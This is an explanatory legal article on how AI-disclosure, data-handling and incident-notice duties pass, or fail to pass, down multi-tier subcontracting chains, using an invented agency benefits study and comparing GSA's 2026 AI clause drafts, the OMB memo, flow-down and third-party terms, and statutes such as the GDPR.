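# AI disclosure and data-handling duties in multi-tier subcontracting chains

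## What is a subcontracting chain, and what counts as disclosing AI use?

A subcontracting chain is the series of contracts that connects a customer with the companies and people who do the customer's work. The customer signs one contract with a prime contractor, which hires other firms for parts of the job. Those firms hire or buy from others, and the customer may never learn the names of the companies at the end of the chain.

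Customers increasingly include terms about AI in their contracts. A supplier may have to tell the customer when it uses AI, and may have to keep the customer's data out of AI training. But the customer agrees to these terms only with the prime contractor, and the AI may be used three contracts further down, by a company whose staff have never read them. Whether the duties still hold that far down the chain is mostly a question of evidence, but answering it requires some definitions.

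### A chain from agency to chatbot

In an invented example, a government agency hires a consulting firm to find out why people drop out of one of its benefit programmes. The consulting firm hires an analytics company to interview former claimants, and the analytics company buys transcription from a vendor. The vendor's software sends each recording to a model developer (a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others) for transcription. The recording and the resulting text are both sent through an API, a programming interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

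The analytics company also hires a freelancer to pull the main themes out of the interviewers' notes. The freelancer is behind schedule and pastes the notes into a chatbot on a personal account.

The consulting firm is the prime contractor. A company's tier is the number of steps it is below the prime, so the analytics company is at tier one, the transcription vendor and the freelancer are at tier two, and the model developer and the company that runs the chatbot are at tier three. Nobody above the freelancer knows that the chatbot company is involved.

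### Who counts as a subcontractor

In ordinary speech, a subcontractor is a firm hired to do part of a job. The official meaning can be much wider. A definition in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, includes any supplier, distributor, vendor or firm that provides supplies or services to a prime contractor or another subcontractor. A purchase order is enough to make a subcontract. Read literally, the definition covers everyone in the example, including the model developer, which has never heard of the agency.

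Few companies would extend the chain far enough to count the transcription vendor as a subcontractor. Suppose the vendor sells the same service to newspapers and law firms at a listed price per minute, on terms customers accept with a click. That is close to a textbook "commercial service", which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 2* (2026) defines roughly as a service sold competitively and in quantity, at catalogue or market prices, on standard commercial terms. The analytics company probably pays for it with a company card and records it as an office software expense.

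Whether the transcription vendor is a subcontractor is a judgment call. The National Law Review's *A Practical Guide to Determining Who Is a 'Subcontractor' Under the FAR* (2026) recommends ignoring labels and asking whether the contractor could perform the contract without the vendor's goods or services. Its main authority is a 2006 dispute in which a contractor had promised flu vaccine to the US military's supply agency, but the manufacturer lost its licence. The contractor argued that the failure was not its own, but the appeals board found that the manufacturer was its subcontractor "by any rational definition of that term". By that reasoning the transcription vendor looks like a subcontractor too, since a study built on interviews needs a record of them. For vendors who serve both the contract and the rest of the business, the guide also recommends considering whether the contractor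 would still need the service without the government contract. The analytics company would, because it transcribes interviews for all its clients, which suggests that the vendor is not a subcontractor.

Money and convenience also affect which vendors a contractor counts as subcontractors. The guide notes that a contractor that counts too few risks breaching the prime contract, while one that counts too many has to deal with commercial suppliers who refuse government-specific terms. A purchasing manager with a deadline has an obvious reason not to count the vendor.

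A company can be a subcontractor under one federal contracting rule and not under another. The August 2025 overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), as the law firm Schwabe pointed out, excludes from "first-tier subcontract" supplier agreements that benefit several contracts or that a company normally charges to overhead. The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, in *204.1701 Definitions*, has much the same exclusion and expressly mentions services. Schwabe takes the 2025 wording to mean that such agreements are not subcontracts under the FAR at all. That seems too strong, because under Part 2 of the FAR a definition from another part applies only within that part, and Part 2's own general list doesn't define "subcontractor".

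A newer approach classifies suppliers by whether they handle data. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for US federal agencies, finalized a contract clause on large language models. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause defines a subcontractor as any firm that supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract and that processes, transmits or handles government data. That would include a click-through vendor that stores the agency's recordings on its servers, but not the cleaners at the analytics company's office.

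### Privity and the flow-down clause

Privity of contract is the general rule that a contract binds only the parties who made it, and that only they can enforce it. According to IRMI's insurance and risk glossary entry *privity of contract*, a contract "may not impose duties on a noncontracting party". UpCounsel lists exceptions, such as statutes and contracts made for a third party's benefit.

Contracts usually address privity with a flow-down clause, which requires a contractor to put the same duties into its own subcontracts. Some of these clauses apply far down the chain. For example, the Practical Guide describes a 2026 federal clause, on diversity programmes rather than AI, that contractors must include in subcontracts at any tier, including commercial ones.

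A flow-down clause requires each company in the chain to copy a duty into its contract with the next. The consulting firm makes a promise to the agency, the analytics company makes the same promise to the consulting firm, and the vendor makes it to the analytics company. The agency gains no new contract with the companies lower in the chain. If one company leaves the clause out, the companies below it are not bound by the duty and probably do not know it existed.

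### Three duties that people run together

"The supplier must be responsible about AI" can mean at least three different duties. A disclosure duty requires a supplier to tell the party above it that it uses AI, which system it uses, and for what. A data-handling duty limits where the customer's data may go and what anyone may do with it. The best-known limit is a ban on training models with the data. An incident-notice duty requires the supplier to report a breach or violation to the party above it within a set time.

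Disclosure sends information up the chain, normally before or during the work. Data-handling limits have to go down the chain with the data. Incident notice also goes up, but only after something has gone wrong, so a company can have that duty for years without anyone finding out whether it works. Flow-down clauses have to pass the wording of all three duties down the chain before any information can come back up.

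A single clause can cover disclosure, data handling and incident reporting, as the first public draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) did. The contractor had 30 days from award to disclose every AI system used in the work. Neither the contractor nor the company behind the AI could train models on government data or move it out of agreed premises without written consent. Either of them had to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours. Only the prime contractor had to draw up the initial list of AI systems, and it could list its suppliers' systems only if they had told it about them.

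In the example, the companies can meet the disclosure duty and still fail the data-handling duty. The transcription vendor might name the developer whose model it uses, and the analytics company and the consulting firm might pass that name up to the agency. But if the vendor's account terms let the developer keep the audio and train on it, the data-handling duty has still failed.

Suppose the vendor chose an account under which the developer deletes the audio immediately and never trains on it, and told nobody that it used a model. The claimants' recordings would be as well protected as the agency could want, but the agency wouldn't know that an AI produced the transcripts, so it would have no reason to ask whether the model made up a sentence in interview 212.

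Incident notice can fail through delay even when the other two have held. Say the developer discovers a breach, and every contract in the chain gives a company 72 hours from the moment it finds out to notify the next one. The developer tells the vendor, the vendor tells the analytics company, and so on up to the agency. With four steps, the agency can hear of the breach 288 hours, or twelve days, after the developer discovered it, without anyone having missed a deadline.

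The word "disclosure" is ambiguous because in security clauses it usually means a leak. The GSA draft uses both senses a few paragraphs apart, requiring contractors to prevent the unauthorized disclosure of data and to disclose their AI systems. From here on, "disclosure duty" always means a duty to inform.

What a supplier must disclose also varies. The GSA draft called for a list of systems. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends that private contracts require vendors to mark deliverables generated with AI as AI-created or AI-enhanced. It separately recommends giving the customer a right to approve the vendor's own suppliers and to be told of changes. A label would not help the agency much, because the agency receives a report by human consultants, and the transcripts behind it may never leave the analytics company. A list of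 systems could reveal the transcription model if it covers suppliers' systems as well as the consulting firm's own. Neither would reveal the freelancer's use of AI unless the freelancer admits it.

### AI that the customer buys and AI that a supplier uses

In the example, the agency bought a study, and a supplier used AI as a tool, much as it might use a spreadsheet program. No one thought of the contract as an AI contract, though the recordings were just as private as they would have been under one. If the agency had bought a chatbot for its call centre, everyone involved would have known that the contract was about AI. The agency could have tested the product and asked who built it, and the seller would have expected terms about models and data.

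Rules for buying AI often leave out the supplier's own tools. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in April 2025, sets the terms on which US agencies buy AI. It does not cover "AI used incidentally by a contractor during performance of a contract" or AI embedded in common commercial products with substantial other purposes. According to a Thomson Reuters legal analysis (2025), the aim is to cover only software that people buy mainly for its AI. These exclusions are sensible because AI is now built into word processors and map programs, and a supplier that had to report every instance would send its customers a long list that few of them would read.

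The March 2026 draft of the GSA clause did not clearly separate AI that the government buys from AI that a contractor uses in its work. It was meant for contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which sounds like purchased AI, but it made contractors responsible for any AI they provided or used in the work and required them to disclose every AI system used to perform the contract. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) pointed out the mismatch and advised firms to prepare even if they only used AI and did not sell it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final version does not apply to a contractor's internal AI tools if the government neither receives nor accesses them, unless the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract) decides otherwise.

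On that basis, the benefits study would most likely have no such AI clause, although ordinary confidentiality terms might still bind the consulting firm. An official who has read that the government now has a clause to protect its data in AI systems could easily assume that the clause covers the study.

### Who has a contract with whom, and who knows what

The table gives the position in the example if nobody volunteers anything.

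| Who | Has a contract with | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Consulting firm | What it asked the firm to promise | Which AI systems handle the interviews |
| Consulting firm (prime) | Agency, analytics company | The agency's terms | That the transcription vendor exists |
| Analytics company (tier one) | Consulting firm, transcription vendor, freelancer | That a vendor makes the transcripts | Which model the vendor uses; that the freelancer uses a chatbot |
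| Transcription vendor (tier two) | Analytics company, model developer | Which model does the work | That the recordings belong to an agency's study |
| Model developer (tier three) | Transcription vendor | That audio arrived on the vendor's account | Whose voices are on it |
| Freelancer (tier two) | Analytics company, chatbot company | That the notes went into a chatbot | What the agency's contract requires |
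| Chatbot company (tier three) | Freelancer | That an account holder pasted in some text | That the text is anyone's work product |

In the transcription branch, the agency doesn't know which model is running, and the vendor, which does, has never seen the agency's prohibition. Each company in between could help supply the missing information by passing on a question or an answer, but it can stay missing even if none of them is dishonest.

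The freelancer's branch is shorter and probably worse. Only the freelancer knows about the chatbot, and they agreed to the chatbot company's terms as a private individual, so the analytics company has no contract with the chatbot company and cannot ask it to delete anything. A flow-down clause in the freelancer's agreement would put the duty on the right person, but the freelancer would still be the only possible source of the disclosure.

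## What do AI clauses in contracts ask for today?

GSA wrote three versions of its AI clause in 2026, each covering a different set of companies below the prime contractor. The March draft covered any company whose AI played a part in the work. The June draft covered any company in one of four roles. The version now in force covers companies that handle government data and also do certain kinds of AI work. The choice also affects other agencies, which buy through GSA's contracts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the June draft for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies order goods and services.

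### Three versions in seven months

GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026, though Alston & Bird dates the same draft to January and the draft itself is dated February 2026. The agency wanted to move fast, and in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), Gibson Dunn expected the clause to enter existing schedule contracts in late March or early April through a "mass modification", one amendment for all of them.

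Contractors at first had two weeks to comment, until March 20. They objected loudly, and GSA (2026) then extended the deadline to April 3. The clause was not in the schedule update GSA had written it for, nor in the next one, released on June 4 (Federal Schedules, *GSA MAS Refresh 32*, 2026).

On June 17 GSA published a heavily revised draft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. GSA (2026) left open whether it would proceed by "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". More than 75 comments followed over the summer. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Palantir, which sells data software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

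GSA added its AI clause through a class deviation, which lets an agency change its contract terms for a whole class of purchases first and go through formal rulemaking later. On September 28, it added the clause to memo RGO-2026-01, which it had first issued in January as Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. The part on technology in the January version covered approvals for software and AI that GSA itself uses and had no terms for suppliers' AI.

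Under the memo's general rules, contracting officers may use a deviation immediately and must use it from a listed date, which for the AI clause was October 19, 2026. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation after public comment. Officers may choose to add the change to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means that the contractor gets something in return. A contract signed in 2025 may therefore run for years without the clause.

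*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* listed November 6 as the date for Refresh 34, another update GSA planned for the schedule contracts. That date could change, since GSA had already delayed its plans for this clause twice. Even if the refresh happened on time, it would not show how many existing contractors had accepted the new terms.

### The March draft made the prime answer for everyone

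In the March draft, "Contractor" meant only the company with a direct contract with GSA. The draft dealt with everyone else through the term "Service Provider". Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* explained this as a company outside the contract that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed an AI system used in the work.

The word "indirectly" makes that definition very wide. If the March draft had governed the benefits study, the Service Providers would have included the transcription vendor, the model developer behind it and the company that runs the freelancer's chatbot. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the draft made contractors responsible for the compliance of commercial AI providers, so the consulting firm would have been responsible for all of them.

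The 30-day deadline for listing AI systems came too early for some work. On day 30 of a study like this one, the analytics company may still be writing its interview questions. It may not have picked a transcription vendor, and the freelancer who will later fall behind schedule may not have heard of the job. A complete list on that date could therefore omit both AI systems that will eventually process the interviews.

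The draft also restricted contractors and their Service Providers to "American AI Systems" and ruled out components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. To comply, a prime contractor would need to know which model its supplier's supplier used and where each part of that model came from. Ward & Berry objected that contractors would be enforcing strict government requirements through chains over which they had little or no control.

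### The June draft sorted suppliers into roles

The June draft narrowed the subject from AI systems in general to large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most chatbots, and covered them only where they processed government data. According to Alston & Bird's summary, GSA defined that data as both what the government submitted to the model and what the model generated in performing the contract.

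This narrowing alone could exclude part of the benefits study. Some transcription products use a model that only turns speech into text, while others use a general model that accepts audio among other inputs. Only the general model is clearly an LLM. The claimants would speak just as candidly in either case, and the analytics company would probably not know which kind its vendor used.

GSA's new draft also replaced the single Service Provider category with four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own flow-down text (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, stressed that the requirements had to apply down the entire LLM supply chain, including to companies that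 might have no part in the prime contract.

Dividing duties by role is useful because a company that trains a model can do different things about its safety than a company that builds the model into a call-centre product. But companies in the middle of a chain often have several roles. The transcription vendor builds another company's model into its own software, runs that software and sells the result as a service. It could plausibly have been an integrator, an operator and a service provider at once, so the analytics company would have had to decide which role's text, or how many of the texts, to put in the vendor's contract. If the vendor sells on click-through terms, there may be no negotiated contract to put them in.

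The duty to list AI remained in June, in a narrower form. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the contractor's obligations included disclosure of all LLMs used, due diligence on suppliers, attestations and a 72-hour notice. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it complies, which the customer accepts in place of outside proof.

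Contractors also got several concessions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists among them a chance to fix a problem before GSA could terminate for cause, a cap on some liability, and an exception for trade secrets in the documentation that contractors had to hand over. A vendor that regards its choice of model as a trade secret could argue that this exception lets it withhold that choice, which the agency wanted to know, though the argument would be weak if GSA asked only for the model's name.

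Developers and their trade groups still disliked the flow-down, and the Business Software Alliance asked GSA to revise it. The chip company Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA moved much closer to that position in the final text, where it dropped the four definitions.

### When the final clause deletes itself

The clause that took effect in October applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent, a document tool with an LLM in it, or something similar. It applies only if the LLM is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it.

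Otherwise the clause is "self-deleting", which means that it has no effect even if it is printed in the contract and nobody strikes it out. The exemption for a contractor's internal tools works this way. According to the Wiley alert, the clause also has no effect when the purchased product's LLM functions are not required, not accessed by the government and not used on government data.

The benefits study falls outside the clause on the first condition, because the agency is buying a report. The AI in the study also counts as "internal" under the exemption as Will describes it, which depends on whether the government receives or accesses the tool. This holds even though the vendor sends recordings to a developer's servers, two contracts away from the consulting firm, which few people would call an internal system of the contractor. The recordings might not have been government data anyway,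 because under the June definition the agency itself would have had to submit them to the model, and here a vendor did. The transcripts would have had a better claim to protection than the recordings, because they were output of a model in performance of the contract.

The contracting officer can extend the clause to an internal tool only after learning that the tool exists. The clause might have provided this information, but by its own terms it no longer applies, so the officer depends on someone volunteering the information, a question in the bidding documents or another contract term. This seems to me the largest gap in the final text for subcontracting, and GSA created it deliberately in response to reasonable complaints. A clause covering all internal use would have applied to every contractor whose staff use an AI feature in their email program.

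### Who receives the flow-down

Suppose the same consulting firm instead sells the agency a call-centre assistant that transcribes claimants' calls and drafts replies. The firm builds it from the transcription vendor's software, which runs on the developer's model. The clause now applies, and the prime has to work out which companies below it must receive the same terms.

The duty applies only to companies that meet the clause's definition of a subcontractor, which depends on handling government data. The company must also design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes that data as part of the product. The definition includes suppliers of suppliers, so the duty extends beyond the first tier.

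The vendor passes both tests. So does the developer, if the audio goes to its servers. But if the vendor downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never receives a call and is not covered, which is consistent with Nvidia's principle. A subcontractor that only stores encrypted backups of the calls handles government data but does no AI work, so the prime apparently need not pass the clause to it. The clause lets hosting, support, security and maintenance companies reach the data "only to the extent necessary", but their contracts must include that limit.

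If the consulting firm hires a freelancer to summarise complaints from the call transcripts, the required flow-down does not cover that person either, even if they paste the transcripts into a personal chatbot. They handle government data but do not build or run the assistant.

Under GSA's one exception for open models, prime contractors need not pass on the requirements about foreign origin, ownership and control for open-source components or "fully open" models. The makers of fully open models publish the code and training data along with the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Models with public weights but private training data do not qualify.

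### Vetting and proof

The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors. A best-efforts promise is generally a promise to try hard, so a contractor can keep it and still end up with a bad supplier. If the consulting firm questions the vendor thoroughly and the vendor lies, the firm has probably met the vetting duty, even though the callers' data is no safer.

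The contractor shows that it complied by pointing to its flow-down terms, its subcontractors' attestations and its due diligence records, all of which the companies in the chain produce themselves. These documents can establish that the vendor received the terms and signed a statement, but not what the developer did with the audio, which the vendor may not know either.

GSA's regulation, in the January memo, bars it from requiring a certification from a bidder or contractor unless a particular statute allows one. That bar arguably doesn't cover a statement that a subcontractor gives to the prime contractor.

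Paragraph (j) gives the agency a more direct check. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the government can run its own automated tests on the version of the system its users have, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. These tests could catch an assistant that invents sentences in a transcript, but not a developer that keeps the recordings, because keeping them does not change the assistant's answers.

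### Deadlines for telling the agency

The contractor has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause. The March draft set the same deadline for a confirmed or suspected incident. A suspected incident is easier to recognise than a material violation, because someone must judge whether a violation is material, and the people judging have a reason to call it minor.

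A separate deadline gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change to the model that makes its outputs more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens its safeguards. The report must state the purpose of the change and the harm found. Zava notes that the period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency gets no advance warning. In the call-centre chain, the developer could change its model in March, the vendor could notice odd transcripts in May, and the consulting firm could still report on time in June.

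Paragraph (i) covers model replacement. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. If an outside provider controls the retirement, the contractor need only pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

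How well this works depends mostly on how early the developer gives notice. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30, 61 days later. If the vendor, the analytics company and the consulting firm were all in the chain and each took the full five business days to pass the notice on, the agency would receive it about three weeks after the announcement and have about 40 days left to test a replacement. If the developer gave only 30 days' notice, the agency would have about nine days.

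### The missing list of models

The final clause probably no longer requires contractors to list every model. Wiley's summary of contractor duties covers vetting, violation notices, proof and help with configuration, but neither it nor Will's account of the changes mentions a list of models. The text may still include a narrower listing duty, since a law firm's summary can leave out smaller duties. But a general list was the most prominent requirement in March, and a lawyer would be unlikely to overlook it.

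The remaining requirements can reveal a model's identity indirectly. Contractors still have to supply certain documentation on request. For agentic systems (AI that carries out a task in several steps), paragraph (f) also lets the agency get a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which model handled a request, which sources it used and which human reviewers had access. The contractor must make this summary available through an API. For the call-centre assistant, such a record could be better than a list, because it would show which model ran on a given day.

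But the duty covers only what the system already does and records. If the vendor's software chooses between two developers' models and keeps no log of the choice, there is no record of it to summarise. If the system lacks a required capability when the contract is awarded, the contractor may offer to develop it on a best-effort basis and provide a stopgap.

### What happens to the data

Besides the text that goes into a model, the final clause protects "government usage context", a category GSA added for records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how it works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July. For example, a developer's usage logs might show a sudden rise in calls about one benefit programme the week before the agency announced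 cuts. Together, those log entries could qualify even though no single one would reveal much.

When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with backups and copies. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a task, and embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that software can search them. A company could delete every audio file and still hold a good deal of the callers' information in these forms.

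The contractor also has to document the deletion in writing. Much of the material will be on the vendor's and the developer's systems, so the consulting firm can document only what those companies tell it. Zava advises private buyers to agree on the format of the deletion record before signing and to check that it covers more than uploaded files.

### How other terms compare

Unlike the GSA clause, the OMB memo of April 2025 instructs agencies and leaves them to write the contract terms. Jenner & Block reads its exclusion for common commercial products as a two-part test of whether the product is widely available to the public and whether the AI is part of something with substantial other uses. A word processor with a writing assistant would pass both parts, but a transcription service would pass only the first, because transcription is all it does. So an agency that bought the transcription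 service directly would have to follow the memo, while an agency that bought a study from a firm whose supplier used the same service would not.

| Terms | What triggers them | What the supplier must tell the customer | Lower tiers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA, March draft | AI used in a contract for AI capabilities | Every AI system used; incidents | Any direct or indirect provider of the AI | List within 30 days of award; incidents within 72 hours |
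| GSA, June draft | An LLM processes government data | Every LLM used; violations | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | 72 hours for notice |
| GSA, final clause | The agency buys a product with an LLM as a material feature, and government data passes through it | Material violations, harmful changes, retirement of models | Companies that handle the data and do AI work on the product | 72 hours, seven days and five business days respectively |
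| OMB memo | An agency buys AI, apart from incidental use by a contractor | Depends on the agency's contract | Depends on the agency's contract | Depends on the agency's contract |
| Private terms recommended in the National Law Review | A vendor uses AI in its deliverables | Which deliverables are AI-created or AI-enhanced; changes of supplier | Customer may approve the vendor's suppliers | On delivery, and when suppliers change |
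| Private terms recommended by Zava | A vendor replaces a model | The provider's own retirement notice and the migration dates | Through the provider's notice | While the old model is still available |

The private terms in the table are recommendations from lawyers and practitioners, and a customer may not get them. Zava suggests copying the structure of the GSA clause into a private renewal but warns customers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. If a mid-sized company asks its software vendor for 30 days of parallel access to a new model, the vendor may reply that its own supplier doesn't offer it.

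The labelling term in the National Law Review's advice depends on how the vendor made the deliverable, so it can cover a report as well as a chatbot. A private client of the consulting firm could therefore have a right to know that AI helped write its report. The agency in the benefits study had no such right, even though its contract included a federal AI clause.

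## How can a duty bind a company that never signed the main contract?

The transcription vendor in the benefits study has never dealt with the agency or seen its contract. Suppose the agency knew that the GSA clause would not cover the study, so it wrote two terms of its own. One bars anyone from training a model on the interviews, and the other requires the consulting firm to report any AI used in the work. The vendor owes the agency nothing under those terms unless it agrees to them or a statute imposes similar duties. The agency can instead hold the consulting firm liable for what the vendor does.

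### Copying the duty into each contract

With flow-down clauses, each party can enforce the duty only against the company directly below it. If the developer trains on the recordings, the vendor can sue the developer, the analytics company can sue the vendor, the consulting firm can sue the analytics company, and the agency can sue only the consulting firm.

This leaves enforcement to companies in the middle, which have little reason to pursue it. Damages for breach of contract normally cover the suing party's own loss, and the analytics company loses almost nothing when a developer's model learns from claimants' voices. It has a loss to recover once the consulting firm claims against it, which will probably happen only after the agency claims against the firm. So the litigation probably has to start with the agency, which knows the least about what happened.

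The analytics company can't add a training ban to the vendor's click-through terms, but those terms might already contain one. An existing ban would protect the recordings just as well until the vendor changed its terms, which companies that sell at list price usually reserve the right to do.

The freelancer is easier to bind, because the analytics company writes its own freelance agreements and can put both duties in them. It would then have a good claim against the freelancer over the pasted notes, but winning would not get the notes back from the chatbot company.

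### Making the prime answer for everyone

The agency can instead make the consulting firm liable for everything that happens below it. This puts no duty on the lower tiers, but it gives the agency one defendant it can identify and gives the firm a reason to monitor its suppliers.

The National Law Review recommends the same arrangement for private AI contracts. It argues that a vendor should accept responsibility for its sub-processors because it is best placed to check and audit them. It also advises customers to strike out terms that disclaim the vendor's liability for third-party components, since the vendor chose them. This is fair to a vendor that picked its own model developer, but less fair to the consulting firm, which didn't choose the developer and is hardly better placed than the agency to audit it.

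This is the only contractual route that gives the agency a remedy for the freelancer's use of a chatbot. If the agency finds out about the pasted notes, it can claim against the consulting firm even though the firm has no contract with the chatbot company. The firm's assets and the contract's liability cap limit what the agency can recover, and a firm that promised only "best efforts" may not be in breach. The agency also can't use the claim to make a developer delete anything, so if the developer has already trained a model on the interviews, the agency may get money while the developer keeps the model.

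### What a clause that "takes precedence" can do

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final GSA clause overrides conflicting terms in a contractor's terms of service, click-wrap (terms a user accepts with a click) and browse-wrap (terms a website treats users as accepting by using it). GSA's March draft also claimed control over the terms of Service Providers, the AI companies outside the contract.

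A precedence clause ranks the documents that make up one contract. Suppose the consulting firm sells the agency a call-centre assistant and attaches a licence that lets the firm improve its products with customer data. The GSA clause overrides that licence because both are part of a contract between the same two parties, and the firm accepted the ranking when it signed.

The developer's terms are part of its contract with the vendor, and the developer never agreed that GSA's clause would outrank them. If those terms allow training on customers' audio, the developer can train on it without breaching that contract. The agency can hold the consulting firm in breach, and the firm can't use the developer's terms as an excuse. But a court would have no contractual ground for ordering the developer to stop.

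Pullin and colleagues wrote that the June draft's clause resolves such conflicts in the government's favour, which is right as between the government and its contractor. They also pointed out that an AI provider may not know it is supporting a federal contract, and a company can't accept a clause it doesn't know about.

An official who logs in to the assistant might click "accept" on the developer's own terms. The government has a decent argument that those terms don't bind it, since a federal employee without contracting authority generally can't commit the United States to a contract. Winning that argument would not bind the developer to GSA's terms.

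### Naming the customer in someone else's contract

Two companies can agree that a third may enforce their contract. US courts let an intended beneficiary sue, but not an incidental one, who merely stands to gain. English law has allowed such claims by statute since 1999. If the contract between the analytics company and the vendor said that the agency may enforce the training ban, the agency could sue the vendor directly.

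The agency would have only the rights in that contract, subject to any cap on liability. The two companies can usually amend or cancel those rights until the beneficiary has accepted or relied on them. The agency would also need a similar term in the vendor's contract with the developer to have any claim under that contract, so this route has the same weakness as copying. Standard commercial terms often state that only the parties can enforce them, and a click-through vendor has little reason to make an exception for one small customer's client.

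The European Commission's 2021 standard contract terms for companies that process personal data include a narrow version. A processor must agree with each sub-processor that, if the processor disappears or becomes insolvent, the customer may end the sub-processor's contract and tell it to erase or return the data. Copying duties from contract to contract cannot solve this problem, because a bankrupt company in the middle has nobody to pass an instruction down. With such a term, the agency could order the vendor to delete the recordings after the analytics company had collapsed, but not while the analytics company was still in business and slow to act.

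The analytics company could add one sentence to its freelance agreement that lets the agency directly demand that the freelancer delete the notes and the chat history. The agency would still have no claim against the chatbot company.

### Getting a signature straight from the lower tier

The agency can also ask the vendor to sign something directly with the agency, such as a short confidentiality agreement or an attestation. A direct agreement removes the privity problem because it creates a contract between the two. An attestation is weaker because it only states facts as of the day of signing. A customer that relied on a false attestation may have a claim for misrepresentation. But a developer that truthfully attests in January that it doesn't train on customer audio hasn't promised not to start in March, so a careful customer would also ask for that promise.

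The March draft of the GSA clause assumed a direct link of this kind between GSA and the Service Provider but did not create one. It would have required both the contractor and the Service Provider to certify in writing to the contracting officer that they had deleted government data, and to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a Service Provider. A developer that had signed nothing could have ignored these requirements, leaving GSA with only its claim against the contractor.

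A direct agreement also requires the customer to know that the vendor exists. In the benefits study, the agency can't ask the vendor to sign until the analytics company discloses the vendor's involvement. The vendor may then refuse, and a large model developer very likely will, which is a problem of bargaining power more than of law.

The agency could instead open its own account with the developer and require the vendor to send the recordings through it. The agency would then have its own contract with the developer, know which model was in use because it chose the model, be able to choose the data retention settings, and probably see the usage records. The vendor's software would have to let customers use their own accounts, and the agency would have to pay the developer and handle some administration.

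A one-page agreement between the agency and the freelancer is easy to arrange, and public bodies often ask individuals on sensitive projects to sign one. It might help more than a flow-down clause that the freelancer skimmed earlier in the project. But a freelancer who is behind schedule may still break the agreement months after signing it.

### Statutes that bind the lower tiers directly

A statute can bind a company that has signed nothing, but only on the subject the statute covers. Four statutes matter most here. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers patients' information. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems, with the heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers IT services for banks and other financial firms.

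| Law | Which lower-tier companies it binds directly | Who can act against them | Must anyone learn that AI is involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Every company that processes personal data for the customer | Data protection authorities; affected individuals | No, but the customer must be able to name every processor |
| HIPAA | Every subcontractor that handles protected health information | The US health department; state attorneys general | No |
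| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Suppliers of parts for a high-risk AI system | National authorities, depending on national penalty rules | The system's maker gets technical information; the customer gets nothing under this article |
| DORA | Only IT providers that EU supervisors designate as critical | EU financial supervisors | No |

### Personal data under the GDPR

If a Danish agency ordered the same study, it would probably be the controller under the GDPR, the body that decides why and how to process the data. The consulting firm would be a processor if it worked on the agency's instructions, and so would the analytics company, the vendor and the developer when they handled recordings on the agency's behalf.

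Article 28 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) turns two of the contractual routes into legal requirements. Under paragraph 4, a processor that engages another must impose the same data protection obligations on it by contract, and the first processor stays "fully liable" to the controller if the second fails to meet them. A processor that doesn't pass on the terms therefore breaks the law as well as its contract, and a regulator can act even if no customer complains.

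Paragraph 2 bars a processor from engaging another without the controller's written authorisation, which can be specific or general. Under a general authorisation, the processor must give the controller notice of any new or replacement sub-processor and a chance to object. Under a specific one, the controller approves each sub-processor by name, and an unanswered request counts as a refusal.

The GDPR also puts some duties on processors regardless of their contracts. Thomas Helbing's *Controllers and Processors* lists keeping records, securing the data and reporting breaches to the controller among these duties. Taylor Wessing's *GDPR Processor Obligations* (2020) explains that regulators mostly dealt with controllers under the older EU directive, whereas processors now have duties of their own and individuals can claim damages from them directly.

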